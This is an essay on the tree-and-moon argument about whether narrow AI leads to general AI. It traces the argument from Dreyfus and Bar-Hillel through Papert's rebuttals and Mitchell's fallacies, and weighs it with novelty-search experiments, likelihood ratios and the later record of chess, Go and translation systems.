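# Is narrow AI a step toward general AI? The tree-and-moon argument, its critics, and what the answer means for long-term AI risk

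## Where the tree-and-moon comparison comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. For most of its history, the field has produced narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to do, or learn to do, about the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some definitions of AGI are much more demanding than others.

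People have long disagreed about whether narrow AI leads to general AI. Some count each new success on a narrow task as progress toward general AI. Their opponents answer with the tree-and-moon argument. Someone who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon but makes no progress toward reaching it, because no tree is tall enough. Likewise, they argue, success on narrow tasks does not show that the methods behind it lead to general AI.

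The answer matters for long-term AI risk, the risk that much more capable future AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who thinks that developing present systems is like climbing a tree to reach the moon has less reason to expect such AI soon, or to think that studying present systems will help with it.

### Dreyfus's man in the tree

The comparison comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In August 1964 he gave an informal talk on AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and the next year he turned it into a paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The paper reviews the field's work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In nearly every area, Dreyfus found dramatic early success with easy tasks, followed by diminishing returns.

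Dreyfus's best example was chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw then presented a chess program, and in its last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus also discussed machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars over ten years. In his judgement, they had mainly gained a better idea of how complicated syntax and meaning are.

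Dreyfus contrasted this record with a claim by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of AI research. They said the field was making tangible progress, and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, "the first man to climb a tree" could report tangible progress toward flying to the moon.

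Taken by itself, the retort is a modest objection to a definition of progress. If progress is measured as displacement, someone who climbs a thirty-metre tree has advanced toward the moon, by thirty metres out of some 384,000 kilometres. Dreyfus objected that a definition that counts this as progress will count anything. In a footnote he gave an example from the anthology, a program that answered questions about baseball in a drastically restricted vocabulary and grammar. The anthology presented the program as an important initial step toward finding out what goes on when somebody understands something.

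The moon was a topical choice, because Dreyfus's readers knew that engineers were working to reach it by rocket. On the page before the comparison, he recalls that in 1959, when flight to the moon was still science fiction, experts expected a reliable machine for reading print within about five years. By 1965 the moon project was well under way and nobody had a versatile print reader in sight.

A page later he uses the tree image again, this time to argue about AI itself. If results are slowing down, one explanation is that the field is moving along a continuum on which each gain is harder than the last, as it is for a body approaching the speed of light. The other is a discontinuity, which he illustrates with the man in the tree reaching for the moon. The two look alike to researchers, since in both cases the same effort produces less than it did last year. But they call for opposite responses,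 because more effort still produces some progress on a continuum and none at a discontinuity.

Dreyfus argued for discontinuity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could master only those in which context either does not matter or can be spelled out completely. He thought significant advances in the rest would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, whose only known prototype was the human brain, but he did not claim that machine intelligence was impossible.

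Dreyfus explains the title in the last pages. Feigenbaum and Feldman had conceded that existing programs stood at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but added that nobody had ever produced evidence of a hurdle that machines could not get over. Dreyfus copied out their passage with the nouns changed, so that a fifteenth-century enthusiast pleads for patience with the philosopher's stone in almost the same words. In his account, the alchemists had one impressive success, getting quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, and because of it they spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. An alchemist who had made many beautifully coloured solutions would have thought it petty of a critic to point out that he had made no gold. In the same way, the man climbing the last branches, hypnotised by the moon, resents whoever shakes the tree and yells "Come down!" Dreyfus suggests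 that if the man had come down, he might have started working on fire and the wheel.

People eventually achieved both goals in this story. They got gold from lead once they worked at the level of the atomic nucleus, and Dreyfus notes that by 1965 they had touched the moon. He advised a change of method and, for the short run, recommended that people and computers work together. He also admitted that he had no proof. Anyone determined to go on can demand an a priori proof of failure, which critics can't easily give, so he asked his readers to compare the promises with the results.

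The results, however, allow more than one reading. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary for translation and had grown gloomy about the prospects, wrote the preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He noted that Dreyfus took agonisingly slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, where others could take it as the normal price of overcoming enormous difficulties on the way to success. Slow progress alone cannot settle which reading is right. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, disputed the argument's other premise, that computers are limited to a crude kind of processing. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he replied that the philosophers Dreyfus cited had exposed the failings of simple models of human behaviour, but that this would count against robots only if computers had to conform to such models, which he said they do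 not. If Papert was right, Dreyfus had at most found the top of one tree, and had not shown that everything a digital computer can run is a tree.

### The first-step fallacy

The 1965 paper builds on an older complaint. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, mathematician and linguist, organised the first conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952. By his own account, he was then probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending three million dollars a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tried to explain why so many of these people had come to feel that a working system was close.

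In their first years, they had solved many problems rather quickly, and an intelligent reader who knew the subject could often make good use of the output. He argued that they had overlooked that these were the simplest problems, and that the "few" left over were very hard indeed. They could therefore learn little from the number of solved problems about how far they still had to go. Dreyfus quoted this passage in 1965 and called the translation story a sort of paradigm for the field, so the link between the two arguments is documented.

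In the same survey, Bar-Hillel also claimed to have an argument that almost proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, in the near future or ever. He advised aiming lower and having a human editor finish the machine's translation.

The name "first-step fallacy" also goes back to him, though this description of how he used it comes from a later, secondhand account, Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023). According to that account, the step from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it correctly. People commit the fallacy when they see a machine take the first step and assume that it will take the second given enough time.

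Bar-Hillel's example, in a talk to the American Society for Cybernetics in October 1967, was that a computer may play the first six or seven moves of a chess game well and still be unable to play the rest. The day before, Papert had claimed to the same audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT had reached the level of a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel added to his prepared remarks that it looked as if he had been wrong. Later he went to MIT to play the program himself. It played by the book, taking about a second over each move, until he lost patience on the tenth move and made one no expert would recommend. The program ran for a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

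The story is limited evidence because it describes one game and comes from an admirer, but it illustrates the fallacy well. The opening was strong, but whatever produced it could not cope once the game reached positions that textbooks didn't cover, and nobody could have known this from the opening moves.

Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) note in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report from the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, that AI programs have beaten human grandmasters in one deep and difficult game after another. So in chess, Bar-Hillel's own example, the remaining steps did follow, even if six good moves didn't justify anyone in 1967 in inferring that they would. This counts against using his warning as a forecast about a single task. It doesn't settle whether any number of chess victories brings a machine closer to holding a conversation,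 which is the question the tree comparison addresses. People confuse the two questions because they now share a name, but the first is about finishing a task and the second is about whether progress on that task helps with a different one.

Bar-Hillel was also aware of the second question. According to Forbes, he told a fable in the 1967 talk about a student who spends months in a circus teaching chess to lions, makes no progress, and decides to teach them intelligent conversation instead. On the last night he asks to stay in the cage, and nobody hears from him again. The moral was that lions lack the capacity, and we do not know what gives it to people.

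### From the man to the monkey

Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's term, and in 2012 he defined it in a way that later writers have used. The fallacy is to claim that the field has been inching along a continuum with AI at its far end ever since the first work on computer intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. He added a comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who thought this was like crediting "the first monkey that climbed a tree" with progress toward a moon landing.

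In Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 version, the climber is a man, and the comparison responds to a definition of progress in one particular book. Stuart Dreyfus's version, which appears in the 2012 paper, uses a monkey and responds to a whole attitude to the field's history. The monkey also makes the comparison more pessimistic, whether or not Stuart intended that. The man can climb down and start work on the wheel, but a monkey will not build a rocket however it spends its time, so the problem now seems to lie in the climber as much as in the route.

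The monkey version reached the current debate through Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) set out to explain why AI keeps passing from confident predictions to disappointment and lost funding. She blamed four fallacies, the first being that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". People see a machine perform amazingly at a narrow task, she argues, and assume the field is that much closer to general AI. She quotes both the definition and the monkey comparison, and agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

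She cites three announcements as evidence that people commit the fallacy. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM itself described Watson, its question-answering system, as "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating program, was described as a "step toward general intelligence". The baseball program's "important initial step" is an earlier example of the same language. Together, the quotations show that people had been talking this way for more than half a century by the time she wrote, but they don't show whether any of the three claims was false.

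Mitchell's claim is also weaker than the comparison she borrows. In the workshop report, Millhouse and colleagues summarise a talk in which she covered the same material. In their summary, a chess computer's intelligence *may* differ significantly from the intelligence people use in everyday life, and advances in the first *may* not carry over to the second. In the comparison, by contrast, the monkey certainly cannot reach the moon by climbing the tree.

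### What "today's AI" refers to

Mitchell's three examples include different kinds of system. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess and it did nothing else, whereas nobody built GPT-3 specifically for any of the jobs people later gave it.

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units in layers, loosely resembling a brain. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over a great many examples until the network's output comes closer to what its makers want. Such networks had been around for decades, but Mitchell recounts that they could take on problems earlier programs could not solve only from around 2010, thanks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

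Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that earn a reward more likely. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, but it could play only Go.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning. GPT-3 was an early example. Because people can write so many tasks as text to be continued, an LLM will attempt almost anything a user types in, from a translation to a computer program, though not always well.

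Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People can easily take a high score on one as a first step toward general AI. Mitchell's examples are tests of reading and question answering on which machines had passed the measured human score. Headlines followed about computers getting better than humans at reading, although each test covered only a very limited version of the skill it was named after.

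The phrase "today's AI" is ambiguous throughout the debate because its meaning has changed over time. In 1965 it meant programs for checkers, chess, theorems in logic and word-by-word translation. One was called General Problem Solver, but its successes were with puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, where somebody had already specified the start, the goal and the permitted moves. In 2016 the phrase still mostly meant systems that each did one thing, most famously AlphaGo. In 2026 it mostly means LLMs, which attempt thousands of tasks.

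The claim that "today's AI is no step toward general AI" has changed meaning as AI has changed. Applied to a chess program, it means that skill at one task won't spread to others. LLMs already work across many tasks, so a critic who says it of them has to mean something else. Critics who still call LLMs narrow may mean that predicting text is one task, however many uses people find for it, or that LLMs do very badly on problems unlike their training data. Others think LLMs have the breadth that every earlier program lacked. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about whether "narrow" describes how a system was trained or what it can do.

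Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, with GPT-3 among her newest examples, and she described an open debate over whether more layers and more training data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Writers who cite her in 2026 are applying a judgement about that generation of systems to much later ones, and they need evidence from the later systems to support it.

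## What the argument proves and what it assumes

How much evidence such a writer needs depends on what they want to conclude. People draw at least three conclusions from the tree-and-moon comparison and often treat them as one. The mildest, the no-evidence claim, is that success at a narrow task is no evidence about general AI. The low-ceiling claim is that current methods can improve only to a point short of what people can do. The no-contribution claim is that work on narrow AI does nothing to bring about general AI.

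Written out, the premises behind them are:

1. A method has succeeded at a narrow task.
2. That success was just as likely whether or not people could reach general AI by developing the method further.
3. The method has a ceiling, a highest performance it can reach however much effort people add.
4. The ceiling is below human-level general ability.
5. Narrow work can help to bring about general AI only if its own methods go the whole way.

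The no-evidence claim follows from premises 1 and 2. The low-ceiling claim follows from premises 3 and 4, and could be true even of a method that had never succeeded at anything. The no-contribution claim depends on premises 3, 4 and 5.

Critics can support something close to premise 2 with plain logic. Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that nobody can tell how a system solved a problem just from the fact that it did. If a general intelligence would pass a certain test and a system passes it, concluding that the system has general intelligence is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, because a system without general intelligence may also be able to pass. For example, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but programs later won by searching through a tree of moves and countermoves.

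This shows that narrow success doesn't prove that a method leads to general AI. Premise 2 is stronger, because it implies that the success shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the method does. Roitblat compares the success to missing cookies, which don't reveal who took them. But missing cookies are still some evidence against a child who was at home all afternoon, and much less against one who was away at camp.

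Even if premise 2 is true, the low-ceiling claim doesn't follow. If we learn nothing from chess victories about whether tree search could lead to general AI, then we haven't learned that it couldn't. Critics who make the low-ceiling claim need a separate reason for it, one that doesn't depend on the tree analogy. Dreyfus argued that people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. Roitblat argues that in current systems people do the hard parts, such as choosing the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts numbers.

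Work with a low ceiling can still contribute something. Dreyfus believed the ceiling was low, but he didn't think the work and money had been wasted, as long as researchers tried to understand their difficulties instead of hiding them. In his view, they had run a crucial experiment, and the result counted against the old idea that all thinking breaks down into discrete steps.

Premise 5 doesn't account for this kind of help. A narrow project can produce a technique that works elsewhere, better hardware, or an instructive failure. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a blog post written soon after Mitchell's paper, makes a related objection. The reviewer argues that once researchers had good chess programs, they could fairly easily apply the same techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of options. The reviewer still agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy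 is real. The two views are consistent because a technique can be useful for a whole class of problems without leading to general AI.

### Why early progress does not reveal the ceiling

Premises 3 and 4 are about ceilings, and an example shows why ceilings are hard to see from below. Suppose a method's performance after effort x is C(1 − e^(−kx)), where C is the ceiling and k sets how quickly the method approaches it. Performance starts at zero and rises toward C as effort grows, but never passes it.

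Let method A have C = 40 and k = 0.05, and let method B have C = 100 and k = 0.02.

| Effort | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 25.3 | 33.0 |
| 50 | 36.7 | 63.2 |
| 100 | 39.7 | 86.5 |

The two methods look alike at first because both start by gaining 2 points per unit of effort (C times k). At x = 5 they are less than a point apart, so a test with an error of a point or two couldn't distinguish them. But if human level is 80, only method B ever reaches it, at about x = 80.

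Dreyfus relied on a slowdown rather than early progress, but a slowdown isn't decisive either. Method B gains 18 points in its first ten units of effort and only about 7 between x = 50 and x = 60, yet it still has more than 30 points to go at that stage.

Someone who knew the formula could do better. The rate of improvement is k times the distance left to the ceiling, so it falls in a straight line as the score rises. Method A starts out gaining 2 points per unit of effort, and by x = 20, with 25.3 points, it is gaining about 0.74. That line reaches zero at a score of 40, which is the ceiling. Real researchers don't know the formula. They do fit curves, called scaling laws, to the prediction error of LLMs, but prediction error is not the same as general ability. Progress may not be smooth either. Roitblat expects general AI to depend on insights that nobody has had yet. If he is right, progress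 might look stalled until those insights arrive, and then only a small step might remain.

What counts as the same method also matters. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of their first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. In the formula, a bigger computer might only move method A further along its curve, or it might raise C.

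Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no digital computer could translate natural language or recognize varied, distorted patterns. Neural networks running on digital computers now do both. He may still have been right that programmers could never achieve this by writing explicit rules. If so, he mistook a limit of that way of programming for a limit of digital computers.

### Dead ends that look like progress

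The man at the top of the tree is at a local maximum. Every small move from there takes him down, although there is higher ground elsewhere. A search that accepts only improvements will stop at such a point. Researchers call a goal deceptive when rewarding closeness to it steers a search into these dead ends. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, the obvious move is to pull your fingers apart, but you have to push them together first to get free.

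Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied the problem with a simulated robot in a maze. They evolved neural networks to steer the robot, letting the networks that scored best reproduce with small changes. The robot could sense its distance from the walls and the direction of the goal, and it had a fixed time to get there. Some corridors brought it close to the goal but ended in a wall.

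They ran the same program with different rewards. In objective-driven search, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. In novelty search, a network scored higher the farther its robot finished from the nearest places other robots had finished, regardless of the goal. The program measured novelty against an archive of past behaviour. As a control, they also assigned scores at random.

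On the medium maze, novelty search and objective-driven search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for objective-driven search. On the hard maze, where the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach the goal, objective-driven search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random scoring in 4 and novelty search in 39. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on even harder mazes. In the most deceptive one, objective-driven search never succeeded in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded 48 times and a variant that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded 67 times.

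So far, this supports the tree-and-moon argument. A robot stuck behind the last wall has one of the best scores in the population, but the score is useless for deciding what to do next. Lehman and Stanley give another example from their work on two-legged walking. A program that rewards distance may reward the robot that falls the farthest, and falling farther probably doesn't lead to walking.

But the same experiments count against the no-contribution claim. On the hard maze, the route to the goal led through places farther from it, and objective-driven search threw out the networks that went there because it judged them by closeness. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains, a reward for closeness prunes the intermediate solutions that the search needs. Useful stepping stones often don't resemble the goal, so it is a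 poor objection to chess programs that they look nothing like a general mind. Dreyfus's own story illustrates this, because he wanted the man to come down and work on fire and the wheel, which look no more like a moon rocket than a tree does.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the more general claim that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing a direction. General AI is one of the most ambitious goals there is. If this claim holds, we should distrust both enthusiasts who say a system looks closer to general AI and critics who say it doesn't.

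None of this shows that chess programs *are* a stepping stone to general AI. Novelty alone doesn't guarantee progress. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of a maze's outer walls, novelty search rewarded robots for wandering off into empty space and succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-driven search succeeded in 2, which is not a significant difference. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is better in general. They also knew their mazes had a way through because they had built them, whereas nobody knows whether any particular route leads to general AI.

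In another variant, Lehman and Stanley had the program record only each robot's final distance from the goal, not its position, and reward distances it hadn't seen before. It then solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40, down from 39. Two robots can be equally far from the goal even if one is near the way through and the other is in a dead end. Two AI systems with the same benchmark score may differ in the same way.

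### How much a success should count

Premise 2 is a claim about the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this success if the method leads to general AI divided by its probability if the method doesn't. Multiplying your earlier odds that the method leads to general AI by this ratio gives the odds you should hold after seeing the success. According to premise 2, the ratio is exactly 1, so the success should leave your odds unchanged.

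The numbers in these two illustrations are invented. Suppose you initially give a method a 10% chance of leading to general AI, or odds of 1 to 9.

- Its developers build a strong chess program. You think a method that leads to general AI would manage this 95% of the time, and a method that doesn't would manage it 90% of the time, because chess yields to specialised tricks. The ratio is about 1.06, and your 10% becomes 10.5%.
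- A single system passes a test made up of many very different tasks, which examiners wrote after its training had ended and for which nobody prepared it. You put the chances at 60% if the method leads to general AI and 20% if it doesn't. The ratio is 3, and your 10% becomes 25%.

Failure counts too. In both cases it would cut the odds in half and take 10% down to about 5%.

This creates a problem for the strict version of premise 2. If success at chess is exactly as likely either way, then so is failure, and the bad chess programs of the early 1960s were no evidence against anything. Dreyfus thought they were. He could keep that view by treating chess as an easy test that a promising method should pass but many hopeless methods would pass too. Failing would then count against a method much more than passing would count in its favor. But a critic who says this has admitted that success is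 at least weak evidence.

In practice, most of the argument is about how easily a method that doesn't lead to general AI could have produced the same result. Roitblat gives a good example involving Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what the drawings in one group share that the others lack. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev built a neural network that solved a version of these problems. He changed the task into a choice between two pictures and first trained the network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing elements. In Roitblat's view, most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's. The ratio for that success should be close to 1, because he had removed the part of the problem that required general ability. The ratio also moves toward 1 when a system may have seen the test answers in training.

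This explains why people can reasonably change their minds about what a success is worth. When it seemed that only a general intelligence could win at chess, a victory would have had a high ratio. Once programmers showed that tree search was enough, the ratio dropped. Such a change of mind is fair when somebody has found out how the machine did it, though people in AI often call it moving the goalposts.

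Asking for more evidence is less fair as a habit. Papert joked about a principle of "modus post ponens" (a play on the inference rule modus ponens), by which critics can always refuse the conclusion and demand one more proof. They can say that the machine plays chess but didn't learn to, or that it learned, but only under artificial conditions and not by talking to people in English. Critics can avoid this charge by saying before the test how likely success would be under each hypothesis.

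Enthusiasts often make their own mistake of counting similar successes as independent evidence. Ten independent results like the chess one would give a combined ratio of about 1.7. But if the same tree search wins at ten board games, the results aren't independent, and the last few add almost no evidence.

### Whether intelligence is like the distance to the moon

We don't need a likelihood ratio to judge the man in the tree, because we know how far away the moon is and roughly how tall trees grow. We also know why they stop, since a tree has to hold up its own weight and lift water to its highest leaves. In the comparison, this knowledge supplies premises 3 and 4.

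With intelligence, we don't know how far there is to go or why an approach would hit a limit. Roitblat says there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it, and no quantitative way to estimate how close anyone is. He raises this objection against enthusiasts, one of whom had put progress at 88%, but it applies equally to a critic who says general AI is still extremely far off.

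Even if we could measure how much general intelligence a system has, nothing we know about intelligence tells us whether to compare systems by subtracting or dividing. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* guesses, using what it calls a "dumb heuristic", that a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%. By subtraction, GPT-3 is only about one percentage point ahead of the chess program and 99 points short of the goal. By division, which the review prefers, GPT-3 has a thousand times as much general intelligence as the chess program and needs only another hundredfold increase.

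The comparison still works as a counterexample to Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress. To support a claim about AI, someone must also argue that AI has a ceiling and say where it is. Dreyfus and his opponents disagreed about both points in the 1960s.

Feigenbaum and Feldman argued that nobody had shown an insurmountable hurdle. Their argument relied on a "continuum of intelligence", an idea they took from Paul Armer, a contributor to their anthology. Armer was more careful. He allowed that machines might have some upper bound, but he saw no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it.

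Dreyfus's parody about the philosopher's stone answers Feigenbaum and Feldman well, because nobody had shown the alchemists a hurdle either, and there was one. But it doesn't answer Armer, who never denied that a limit might exist. To answer him, Dreyfus had to argue that the limit was near, and he pointed to the field's difficulties at the time. He thought researchers had done well with mechanical dictionaries and checkers and, because they believed in a continuum, expected the same success with ordinary language and chess. He argued that the possible lines of play in chess multiply so fast that a difference of degree becomes, in practice, a difference in kind.

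Much of Papert's 1968 rebuttal attacks this step. He distinguished three of Dreyfus's claims: that machines have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what machines could already do. He replied that knowing a limit exists doesn't help a researcher unless someone can say where it is. Computers can't draw a round square, but people can't either. He thought the claim that the limit was near depended on the claim that the field had stagnated, which he denied.

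Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers, and he judged each project by how intelligent its machine was. Papert thought this was like judging people who work on aerodynamics by whether they can fly. When a field specialises, an outsider can easily think it has stagnated. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s people who could do neither were solving the problems of supersonic flight.

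Papert also checked the supposed difference in kind between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert calculated that this would take more than a year at a microsecond per line of play, even with only five legal moves at each turn. The possibilities grow exponentially in both games, with about 7 legal moves per position in checkers and 30 in chess. Papert complained that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers can play chess, yes or no, when some computers can play it to some degree. Dreyfus also took the failure of one algorithm as a sign that the problem had no solution.

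While one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's chess program, and Dreyfus lost badly. Papert thought this left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If the program was a significant development, the kind of evidence Dreyfus had used to locate the boundary was unreliable. If it wasn't, because it hadn't become world champion, then the boundary was somewhere above most human players, and researchers who wanted only ordinary human competence weren't deluding themselves.

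He also answered Dreyfus's contrast between the moon project and the print reader. The moon project's research budget was about 10,000 times larger, he said, and several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by then.

All this removes much of Dreyfus's evidence for a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. A program that beats a philosopher at chess may still be useless for anything else, and Papert granted that a program that does just one thing well is not much like an intelligent person. He expected real intelligence to take a great deal of built-in knowledge, perhaps more than one programmer could get into one IBM computer. He said that some things are impossible for any finite machine and that others have to wait for better theory, but he thought the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot were a lack of money and a lack of talented people. These obstacles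 differ from the one in the tree-and-moon argument, where more money and more climbers would not help the man reach the moon.

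## Where earlier specialised systems led

Dreyfus and Papert were arguing about the future, and sixty years later we can look at what became of particular specialised systems. A system might itself have gone on to do more, or it might have stayed narrow while people used its method to build something broader. If the no-contribution claim is right, we should find no cases of either kind.

### How the early predictions turned out

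Simon's chess prediction was one of four he made in 1957, all of which Dreyfus quoted at the start of his paper. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. He made a claim about general AI as well, saying that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

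None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. The one about chess took until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

Dreyfus examined an early candidate in mathematics, a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. A reviewer had praised the program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice. The proof shows that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and it goes back to Pappus, around the year 300. Gelernter expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they weren't. A more convincing case came in 1996, when a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. The music prediction is hard to score because the result depends on which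 critics you ask, and most theories in psychology are still not programs.

So Simon was more accurate about whether these things would happen than about when. He was also wrong about how they would happen. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power. The programs they had in mind used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try. But heuristics were already doing worse than plain calculation. The three men's Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 without them in under five minutes.

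Dreyfus made forecasts too, and his are easier to check, because he sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave a verdict on each.

| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | His verdict on digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (meaning and context don't matter) | Word-by-word translation, learning nonsense syllables | Can do it | Done by 1965 |
| Simple formal (fixed rules, few enough possibilities to calculate) | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Can do it | Done; in 2007 researchers proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly from the start |
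| Complex formal (fixed rules, too many possibilities) | Chess, Go | Can do it only to a small extent | Chess fell in 1997 to search, Go in 2016 to neural networks combined with search |
| Non-formal (context matters and nobody can spell it out) | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Cannot do it | Neural networks took over translation and image recognition in the 2010s |

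For a couple of decades this table was a better guide than anything Simon had said, but Dreyfus turned out to be wrong about both of the difficult areas. He meant all digital computers, not just those of his day, because he wrote in a footnote that the machines able to do non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers".

### Whether Dreyfus was right about rules

The defence that Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, if not about digital computers, depends on his argument about language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in turn. A computer that can handle only definite meanings would have to settle every word before it could settle any, which is circular. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem by leaving meanings a little vague and making them only as precise as the occasion requires. He called this ambiguity tolerance and said that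 digital computers lack it by definition.

He made the same point about chess. A programmer who wants to define "danger" has to consider whether another piece defends the threatened one, whether capturing it would expose a king, who is ahead, and so on. Some of these must themselves be defined in terms of danger, so the definition is circular unless the programmer cuts it short, which makes the program play crudely.

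Dreyfus thought that only Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had seen how deep the problem went. Shannon had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components don't have simple, easily described functions. This is a fair description of a neural network, in which it's usually hard to say what any one unit is for. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. The arithmetic is exact, but the meanings that the numbers represent are vague. A network can represent the word "bank" with a few hundred numbers that place it between rivers and money, and then shift those numbers as it processes the rest of the sentence. Dreyfus seems to have assumed that a machine whose components work in definite ways can represent only definite meanings.

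The defence works fairly well for language, and people who build neural networks have tended to accept it. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) note in *Toward the Starting Line* that Dreyfus met hostility while researchers who favoured explicit symbols dominated the field, and that neural-network researchers were more receptive to him.

Dreyfus's account also fits Go. In his table, he wrote that playing chess or Go takes "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo used a similar combination of neural networks to judge positions and a search to work through the moves.

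Chess is the exception. Deep Blue's engineers, with help from grandmasters, worked out by hand how it should score a position, and the program then searched ahead through possible moves. Dreyfus had expected this approach to remain poor, but it beat the world champion. Deep Blue's definition of danger was still crude, but it could usually determine whether a piece was in danger by looking far enough ahead.

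The defence also faces a practical objection. Anyone who followed Dreyfus's long-run advice would have looked for a non-digital machine, but the approach that worked was a different kind of program on much faster digital machines.

### Chess, expert systems and Watson

Deep Blue is still the best single example supporting the tree-and-moon argument. In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess, and did so by examining about 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips. IBM retired it after its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov.

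John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought chess could have been more useful than this. Geneticists study fruit flies, which breed quickly, to learn how heredity works in general, and he had hoped researchers would use chess to learn how people manage to consider so few moves. Instead, he complained in 1997, computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned some science, but mostly they would have had very fast flies. If McCarthy was right, the trouble was partly that people working on chess wanted to win, and faster search was the surest way to do it.

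Programmers kept using search in chess engines, and a different form of it was part of AlphaGo. But search alone never produced a program that could hold a conversation.

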